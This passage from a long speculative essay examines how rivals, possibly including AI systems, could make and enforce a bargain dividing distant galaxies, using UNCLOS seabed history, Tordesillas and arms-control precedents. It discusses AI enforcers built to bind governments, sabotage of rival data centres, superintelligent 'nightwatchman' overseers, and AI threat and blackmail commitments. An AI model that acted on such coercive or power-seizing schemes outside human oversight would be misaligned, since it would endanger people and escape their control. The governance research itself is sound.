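Potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper lie scattered over large parts of the deep Pacific floor. In the 1970s, many governments and mining companies expected to start collecting them soon. Developing countries feared that the few states with the technology would take them all.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, was meant to prevent this. Its rules for "the Area", the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, are set out in the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*. The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, and no state, company or individual may appropriate any part of it. The International Seabed Authority, acting for mankind, decides who may mine and is supposed to share the proceeds equitably, with particular attention to developing countries. Members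 must also cooperate in transferring mining technology to those countries and to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company.

The negotiators found a way to share something whose value they couldn't estimate. A company applying for a site had to outline an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Since the company didn't know which part it would get, it had good reason to divide the area evenly. Rivals could divide galaxies the same way if they valued them alike but knew little about them.

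The seabed rules were one part of a much larger exchange. Coastal countries gained rights to the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, naval powers secured passage through narrow straits, and developing countries obtained a share in future mining. Governments had to accept or reject the convention as a whole. President Reagan refused to sign it in 1982 because of the seabed rules, particularly the requirement that private miners hand over technology. A year later he announced that the US would still follow the convention's rules on navigation and expected other countries to respect its rights under them.

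The US broke no promise, because it had never accepted the seabed rules. But it got most of the immediate benefits and avoided the payment due later. A linear valuer in a cosmic bargain would be in a similar position to the developing countries, since its partners would benefit from its restraint immediately but wouldn't have to hand over galaxies until the distant future.

### Easier terms for a resource nobody was mining

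Congress had already passed a law in 1980 letting the US license its own companies to mine the international seabed. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes it as an interim measure while countries were still negotiating the convention. Congress claimed no sovereignty over the places where Americans would mine, and it later took the same approach to space. In 1984 the US and seven other industrial countries agreed to avoid licensing overlapping sites. That year the US also issued two exploration licences, which Lockheed Martin still holds, according to *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency in charge of the licences.

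The mining boom never came. Metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s, and companies could get the same metals more cheaply on land. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* recounts that the UN secretary-general began informal talks on the industrial countries' objections in July 1990. The resulting 1994 agreement ended production limits and compulsory technology transfer. It also changed the voting rules so that small groups of countries could block decisions, according to UNCLOS Debate, which argues for the US to withdraw its signature. The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to a note to the *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

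The revision brought most of the outsiders into the convention. All seven industrial countries that had coordinated their licences with the US joined between 1994 and 1998. The US signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or the convention.

Developing countries thus gave up some of their main gains from 1982 when the nodules seemed worth very little. Low expectations probably made this easier, since neither side was giving up immediate profits. But communism had also collapsed in Eastern Europe, and the agreement's preamble mentions "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches". By 1993 the convention was also about to enter into force with hardly any industrial members, which gave the negotiators a deadline.

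### The return of American licensing

Interest in the nodules has revived because batteries and weapons need the metals in them. The richest known area, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico, covers about 4.5 million square kilometres and holds an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). Security matters at least as much as demand. China refined 78% of the world's cobalt in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure quoted in PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

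In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining "both within and beyond national jurisdiction", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), which lists countering China's influence among the aims. He also told officials to assess whether sharing the benefits internationally was feasible, according to Akin's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025). The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had made such sharing an obligation for all who joined. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit together.

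The leading applicant is an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. It first asked to mine about 25,000 square kilometres and now wants about 65,000, or 1.4% of the zone. Legal 500 reports that parts of this area overlap with sites where the firm's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga already have exploration contracts from the Authority. Those contracts cover areas reserved for developing countries under the rule for dividing sites. The company therefore gained access to the seabed through the international system and is now seeking permission to mine from a country outside it.

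The Metals Company does not have that permission yet. It said NOAA expected to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). But that decision is only about whether to certify the application. Certification confirms, among other things, that the firm has the money and technology for the work. NOAA would then have to study the environmental effects before issuing a permit, as Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) explains. NOAA has already certified the firm's separate application for exploration alone, and conservation groups sued over it in September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

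The Authority's members have struggled to respond. Blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that their 2026 assembly ended without agreement on mining rules and that more than 45 countries now support a moratorium. Before the meeting, Global Times' *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race* reported a plan to ask an international tribunal about mining by non-members. But the environmental group WWF said afterwards that, apart from the budget, the only significant decision was to give mining companies provisional observer status. The Authority is also investigating whether the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries have broken their contracts.

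In 1982, members promised to share the proceeds equitably, but as of April 2026 they still hadn't agreed how, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The word "equitable" was easy to agree on in 1982 because there was nothing to share. A cosmic bargain that promised the linear side a "fair share" of the distant galaxies could run into the same trouble. Naming a percentage or a region would at least settle the amount.

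Expectations have caused all this conflict, since nobody has yet mined the Area commercially. PJ Media traces a figure of $16 trillion in a recent stock promotion to a 2019 estimate for metals across the whole region, and points out that the value of metal on the seabed is a poor guide to the cost of delivering it to a factory. Prices suggest that investors are cautious even in America's own waters, where the federal government clearly controls the seabed. In November 2026 a company bid $6 million for exploration rights to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, according to *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026).

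### Outsiders, new terms and rising value

The Treaty of Tordesillas is an older example of rivals dividing what they had not seen. In 1494 Spain and Portugal drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with new lands to the east going to Portugal and those to the west going to Spain. The people who lived in those lands had no say. For the most part, Spain left the route around Africa to Portugal, and Portugal left most of the Americas to Spain. But the treaty set no line on the far side of the world, and both countries claimed the Moluccas, the islands that produced cloves. In 1529 Spain, short of money, sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats and accepted a second line in the Pacific. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side, while Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far west of the first line. A treaty of 1750 abandoned the old division and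 mostly let each country keep what it occupied. France, England and the Netherlands never accepted that two kingdoms could divide the world, and they sent their own explorers, traders and settlers across the line.

Outsiders did the most damage when they could take the resource themselves. France could build ships, and the US can license and protect a mining company. Most countries in the Moon Agreement, by contrast, lack the means to mine the Moon. A cosmic bargain would therefore need to bring in everyone likely to be able to launch ships to other galaxies, including AI systems and countries that catch up later. Excluding outsiders might be easier than it was in the sixteenth century, since all the ships would have to start near Earth. But outsiders would have good reason to regard the bargain as a seizure of power if the parties could stop them from leaving.

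New terms often favoured those who already occupied the resource or could use it. The 1750 treaty rewarded Portuguese settlement in Brazil, and the 1994 agreement gave the countries with mining technology much of what they wanted. If cosmic bargains follow this pattern, the linear side is most vulnerable after it has shown restraint but before it launches its ships, because it has given up its chance of victory and occupies nothing. Once it has settled the distant galaxies, it would probably do well in any renegotiation over them, as its partners would in any over Earth.

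Planned renegotiation can encourage parties to join an agreement. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join, and it favours the same approach to space resources. Intelsat's members could judge the early terms by a satellite service they were already using. The linear side would have no galaxies even after a million years, so it could judge an interim deal only by its partners' promises.

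These cases are too few to show that rising value usually destroys agreements. Cloves made the Moluccas worth fighting over, but Spain and Portugal eventually settled the matter with a payment, and the ban on claims in space survived the dispute over geostationary orbit. The seabed case does show that a resource can become more valuable to a state because a rival controls the alternatives, even if its citizens' wants haven't changed. A satiable government that sells its claim to distant galaxies could change its mind for the same reason if it came to see the buyer as a threat.

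## What would hold the parties to a bargain paid far in the future

The linear side bears most of the risk that the other side will change its mind. It slows its AI projects or shares control of them within a few years, but it may not launch its ships for generations.

### How much trust the linear side needs

The linear side faces the same condition as the linear AI described earlier. If a broken promise or a lost race would leave it with nothing, it should accept a deal only if q × s is greater than p, where q is its confidence that the promise will be kept, s is the share of the galaxies promised and p is its chance of winning everything by racing. If it is promised 95% of the galaxies and has a 40% chance of winning, it has to be more than 42% confident that the promise will be kept. With a 90% chance of winning, it has to be about 95% confident, and few promises between governments deserve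 that much confidence over a century.

The linear side needs less trust if it can secure some galaxies before it gives up its lead. The table shows how confident it has to be of receiving the rest of a 95% share.

| Chance of winning by racing | Nothing secured in advance | 20% of galaxies secured | 50% of galaxies secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 27% | No trust needed |
| 70% | 74% | 67% | 44% |
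| 90% | 95% | 93% | 89% |

Advance payment helps an underdog much more than a front-runner. Galaxies are also hard to hand over in advance. The nearest equivalent is to let the linear valuers launch some of their ships early, since later ships travelling at the same speed would never catch them.

The satiable side could instead take on more of the risk. If its rival has a 90% chance of winning, the satiable side has only a 10% chance of getting what it wants by racing, so it should prefer any deal it thinks is more than 10% likely to hold. For example, it could agree to let the linear side keep its lead in AI until the first ships have left. But this would postpone the slower development that the satiable side may want most.

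The promise has to hold only until the ships are out of reach, but that could take a long time. Suppose each generation of the satiable side has a 1% chance of repudiating the deal. A linear side with a 40% chance of winning could accept a wait of about 86 generations, but one with a 90% chance could accept only five. If a generation lasts 30 years, the linear side loses an average of about six million galaxies to the risk of default for each year it waits, compared with only about three to the expansion of space. A linear valuer willing to delay its ships for a century under a secure agreement might therefore insist on launching them as soon as possible under an insecure one.

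### What each side would gain by breaking the deal

The satiable side has almost nothing to gain by breaking its promise, as long as it stays satiable. With 5% of the reachable galaxies, it would have a billion. Suppose one galaxy provides half of everything it could want, as in the formula Q/(Q+1), where Q is the number of galaxies. Taking the other 19 billion would then add less than a billionth of that maximum, so a mild dislike of lying would be enough to make it keep its promise. The bargain could fail if its successors have larger appetites, or if a government starts to see its partner's holdings as a threat.

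The linear side's temptation to break the deal depends on its current chance of winning, which can change after it signs. Suppose it has a 40% chance at first and is 70% confident of receiving 95% of the galaxies if it keeps the deal. The deal is worth 66.5% of the galaxies to it, so it should break the deal if its chance of winning ever rises above 66.5%. If the race continued in secret and the odds shifted gradually until one side was certain to win, there would be a 60% chance of the linear side's odds passing that threshold at some point. The restraint therefore has to keep the odds from shifting.

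Ordinary penalties won't do much to enforce the bargain once a state is about to dominate the world. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* points out that such a state has little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation.

The linear side might also become dominant without breaking any rule. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how a country could do this through growth alone. Once AI systems and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, so growth may keep accelerating. In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two parties that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, the smaller economy grows less than threefold in the time the larger one grows 16-fold, and its share falls to a tenth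 of the total.

A country needs more than half of world output to do this, because the others could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the essay estimates that a comparable rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

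The essay's main doubt is whether a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. The country would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make, and most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AI systems do the research, because rivals can't plant human spies in a project with no human staff. The commenter thinks even a small country with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow the rest of the world unless other countries attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

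A satiable side that kept only Earth would be at a serious disadvantage in such a contest, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. It should insist on keeping at least the solar system, even if its citizens would never use most of it. The linear side would lose very little by agreeing. The linear side would also have little reason to return and take the Milky Way after settling other galaxies. The Milky Way emits only about a billionth of the starlight within reach, so a war that put more than that fraction of the linear side's holdings at risk would not be worthwhile. But a strictly linear valuer would still want the Milky Way if it could take it without risk.

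### Growing in step

Both sides could keep the odds from shifting by growing at the same rate. Under the scheme in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, each side watches the other and retaliates if it grows too fast or tries to take more than its share. This replaces one large promise with a long series of small ones. It works if each side can see what the other is doing, if no single breach can decide the contest, and if both care enough about the future to give up a quick gain.

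The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest models. Satellites let each government check that the other was keeping to the limits agreed under SALT in the 1970s, and START later added on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences. Since neither country could protect itself from retaliation, neither had much to gain by striking first. AI rivals might similarly agree to leave some of their own systems open to attack.

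A patient linear valuer easily meets the third condition because it cares about distant gains as much as immediate ones, but a government facing an election may not meet it. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a side might secretly assemble the technology for a sudden breakout. Missiles in silos are large and easy to count, whereas a better training method can fit in one researcher's notes. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice, as the US did in 2002, and six months could be a very long time in a race between self-improving AI systems.

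Retaliation also has to be severe. If a failed breakout would leave it with nothing, the linear side that values its deal at 66.5% of the galaxies will attempt a breakout only if its chance of success is above 66.5%. If it expects to keep 30% of the galaxies after failing, it will attempt one at any chance above about 52%.

### Sabotaging a rival that pulls ahead

A state can also deter a breakout by threatening to disable its rival's AI projects. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* cites a 2025 proposal of this kind by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. If each side can hit the other's data centres with cyberattacks or bombs, the leader needs a much larger advantage before it can safely break the agreement.

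This method suits a satiable state that has fallen behind, because it can protect its share without catching up or trusting the leader's good intentions. But the state has to notice the breakout in time and be willing to attack a powerful rival on uncertain evidence. If it attacks a project that was keeping to the agreement, it may start the war that the bargain was supposed to prevent. The leader can also spread out its computers or bury them to make them harder to attack.

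The threat of sabotage protects the linear side less well. That side can threaten its partner's data centres while both are still developing AI, but it mainly worries about what the partner will do decades later, when the ships are ready to leave. It would need to keep the ability to retaliate throughout that time without using the same ability to seize power.

### AI systems that enforce a deal against their makers

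People and governments find it hard to commit because they can change their minds. Advanced AI might remove that freedom if each side put an AI system in charge of retaliation and designed it to respond even when its owners would rather give in. The Soviet Union reportedly built a crude version, Dead Hand, to launch nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Unlike Dead Hand, an AI system could respond to small breaches with small punishments.

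Each government could also build a system that damages its own economy or armed forces if it breaks the agreement. This would help the linear side most if the system controlled something the other side would need in order to seize the galaxies, such as the launch sites.

Both designs move the problem of trust to the machine. A government can inspect its own system thoroughly, but its rival must verify that the system has no hidden exception and that nobody has built a second set of launch sites elsewhere. The paper expresses hope that AI could help each side check the other without revealing secrets. If that proves impossible, a government might pretend to bind itself while remaining free to break the bargain.

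The two sides could instead build a joint enforcer, with its own armed forces and AI systems committed to the terms of the deal. No such global enforcer has been possible before, partly because everyone would try to take control of it. The paper suggests that an AI enforcer might resist this if both sides designed it together and could check its motives. It would also have to be stronger than either government, so both could lose everything if they made a mistake in its design.

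Rivals could take the less drastic approach of merging some of their functions until neither can easily manage alone. The early members of what became the European Union did this gradually with trade policy and competition rules, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib, whose work the paper cites, propose that major powers develop frontier AI jointly. Shared laboratories would make a secret breakout harder, but Britain's departure from the EU in 2020 shows that a member can still leave if it accepts the losses.

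The paper is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods could work. But it warns that the people in charge might find the best methods too strange or untested, since they would have to adopt them before anyone had much experience with them.

### Asking for less restraint at a time

A smaller deal needs less trust because neither side gives up its whole position. Suppose a linear front-runner slows down enough to reduce its chance of winning from 90% to 85%. In return, its satiable rival promises it 95% of the galaxies if the rival wins. The front-runner depends on that promise only in the 15% of cases where it loses, so it gains from the deal if it is more than 35% confident that the rival will keep its word. It would need to be 95% confident to abandon the race.

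The rival's chance of getting what it wants rises from 10% to 15%, and its promise requires it to give up almost nothing. The front-runner could give up equally little by promising to leave the rival the Milky Way. If both believed these promises, losing the race would no longer be a disaster for either. But the satiable side would be relying on a promise from a winner that no longer needed anything from it, and the race would continue with all its dangers.

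The parties can also limit how long a deal lasts. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would turn out to be. That flexibility may have made the treaty possible. The linear side could similarly agree to slow down for five years and then decide whether its partner deserved another five, though it would not want a time limit on its claim to the galaxies.

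*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* notes that parties may accept some risk that a deal will collapse, especially if they can recover what they staked. The linear side can recover money or computers but not a lost lead. Short commitments limit how much of its lead it puts at risk.

### Defence and distance

Once the ships have arrived, physical distance may do much to hold the parties to the bargain. If settlers can defend a star or galaxy far more easily than others can conquer it, each side can keep what it has without a higher authority. The satiable side would be safe in the Milky Way, and its successors could do little to take back the galaxies it had sold.

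*Celestial Anarchy* makes the similarly hopeful argument that companies in space today could enforce property rights privately, as people on Earth have often done where no government did it for them. This is plausible for firms that trade repeatedly and can refuse to deal with a cheat, but much less plausible for a promise between galaxies, because news travels so slowly between them.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run blissful minds, which Andy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl may look just like one running blissful minds. Even if Earl discovers that Andy has cheated, the news reaches him more than two million years late. Earl has kept his side of the bargain all that time, so refusing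 to continue is a weak punishment.

Defence also protects people who break the rules. If nobody can conquer a settlement, nobody can stop it by force from filling its galaxy with suffering. If physics allows anyone to trigger vacuum decay, one reckless settlement could also destroy its neighbours. And before the ships leave, the two sides still live close together, so distance doesn't protect them.

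### Governing other star systems

Governments would have trouble enforcing a bargain even at stars much closer than Andromeda. The Outer Space Treaty requires them to oversee private missions, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) examines the physical limits on exercising such authority in other star systems. An order from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and the reply takes as long. A fleet would be slower, and by the time it arrived, settlers with self-copying machines could have built an industry larger than Earth's. On this reasoning, a government near the Sun could rule at most a handful of the closest stars.

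A government that wanted to keep control could limit its machines to gathering energy and matter and bringing them home. This would waste part of what they gathered. It would also suit a near-far bargain badly, because the linear side would be bringing resources from distant stars back to its partner's neighbourhood.

Forethought proposes instead sending the authority along with the settlers. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI system that enforced a short list of rules against seizing other people's resources, endangering the universe or creating suffering on a huge scale. It would remain stronger than anyone in the new settlement and let no further probes leave without a copy of itself. The settlers could otherwise govern themselves. They could also ask it to enforce voluntary contracts, so the nightwatchman in Andromeda could make sure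 that Andy ran the copies of Earl.

For the near-far bargain, the nightwatchmen could stop the linear side's settlers from returning to the Milky Way and the satiable side's descendants from settling the galaxies their ancestors sold. They could also enforce a ban on misery, which many satiable people might require before selling. Every ship must start from near Earth, so whoever controls the first launches can apply these rules to all later settlements.

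The nightwatchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping the rules, about 20 would escape. Forethought hopes that backup systems, error correction and mathematical proofs about software could make failures rarer than this. But identical nightwatchmen could all share a fault, and using several designs would increase the chance that at least one was flawed.

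The rules might also be wrong. A long or rigid code could prevent moral progress across the universe, while a short or easily changed one could let dangerous settlers get around it. Enforcement would require extensive surveillance, probably of every large factory, which some people would consider a serious loss in itself. Forethought says it would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although this would leave nobody to prevent suffering inside them.

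People may want to delay the first launches until they have thought carefully about the rules. The satiable side would lose little by waiting, but the linear side would have to rely on its partner's promise for longer. The two sides could solve this by agreeing early to control the launch sites jointly, so that neither could claim galaxies while they settled the details.

### Whether settlers with rules would lose the race

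A bargain would also be useless if settlers who followed its terms always arrived too late. Rivals who cared only about expansion might send faster ships and take the galaxies first. Carl Shulman has argued that settlers with good aims could expand almost as fast.

He compares two civilisations that start out at about the same time and place. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. Both would send robotic probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs an enormous library of technical knowledge and star maps, so instructions to create happy lives after the expansion might add only a billionth to its stored information. Since the data is a small part of the probe's mass, he estimates that the extra instructions might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. At that rate, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind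 over ten billion light-years.

Such a small handicap would matter if the race went on forever, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. The civilisation with good aims can therefore copy its rival's methods until it has reached the last accessible galaxies, and only then turn to making people happy. Computers can also check several copies of their instructions against one another, so the original aims are much less likely to change than the genes of a living species.

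This argument applies just as well to a linear valuer who wants paperclips. It also suggests that probes could carry the terms of a bargain without losing much speed. A nightwatchman that had to inspect factories and overpower rebels might be heavier than a few instructions, but it could build most of its equipment after landing.

Matching a rival's speed could still use up a lot of resources. If settlers on both sides burn whole stars to make their ships slightly faster, they destroy part of what they are competing for. Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be. An agreement on who gets which galaxies would remove most of the reason to race, as long as outsiders couldn't ignore it.

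### Promises and threats use the same tools

An AI system that can commit its owner to handing over a galaxy can also commit its owner to carrying out a threat. The near-far bargain also leaves each side with little to lose by doing so. The satiable side can trade away distant galaxies because it hardly values them, so it would lose little by wrecking the linear side's ships. The linear side would lose hardly anything by devastating the Milky Way. After signing, either could demand more and threaten to destroy what the other cared about most.

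Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the worst threats are threats to create something terrible, because they usually put more pressure on the victim than threats to destroy something good. The victim loses resources if it gives in, but if it refuses and the other party carries out the threat, part of the universe becomes much worse than empty.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives some arithmetic for the second case. If people spend 1% of all resources on the worst possible threats, and good and bad count equally, the value of the future falls by two percentage points. It loses one point because those resources produce nothing good, and another because they produce something bad. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, the whole future becomes worse than nothing. The table extends his calculation to other cases, assuming that people use all remaining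 resources as well as possible.

| Resources spent on carrying out threats | Bad counts the same as good | Bad counts 4 times as much | Bad counts 10 times as much | Bad counts 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 89% | −1% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | −10% | −910% |

MacAskill estimates, based on unpublished work on moral uncertainty, that bad things should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. With those weights, threats that used 1% of resources would leave most of the gains from trade intact, but threats that used 10% could destroy them. Nobody has good evidence about whether 1% or 10% is more realistic. Forethought says that it hasn't studied threats closely, and that researchers publish little about them because even learning about the subject may make threats more likely.

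Laws against blackmail and violence offer one model for limiting threats, but it is hard to define a threat precisely enough for a universal law. Suppose a front-runner says it will keep racing unless it gets some galaxies. If it would have raced anyway, it is describing its fallback. If it started racing only to get something in return for stopping, it is much closer to a blackmailer. The words are the same either way, so the victim may be unable to tell which it faces. Forethought doubts that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, or that such a system would last.

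Machines that might be blackmailed could commit never to give in. A blackmailer who knew this in advance would gain nothing by making the threat. But if the blackmailer had already committed just as firmly to carrying out the threat, the victim would refuse and the blackmailer would carry it out.

MacAskill also points to Tobias Baumann's work on "surrogate goals", which proposes giving an AI system an additional aim that nobody else cares about, such as preventing a particular kind of metal sphere from existing. If the system dislikes those spheres as much as it dislikes suffering, a blackmailer can threaten to make spheres instead of threatening torture, and carrying out the threat would do no real harm. This works only if the blackmailer believes that the system cares about the spheres, and it doesn't stop the system from giving in to the threat.

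A ban on creating misery would be more direct if nightwatchmen could enforce it, because blackmailers could not carry out the worst threats, whatever they had promised. Forethought thinks people should try hard to prevent such threats even if doing so requires sacrifices. Distance would also help protect Earth, since settlers too far away to send a message back could neither threaten Earth nor collect a ransom from it, though they could still threaten their neighbours.
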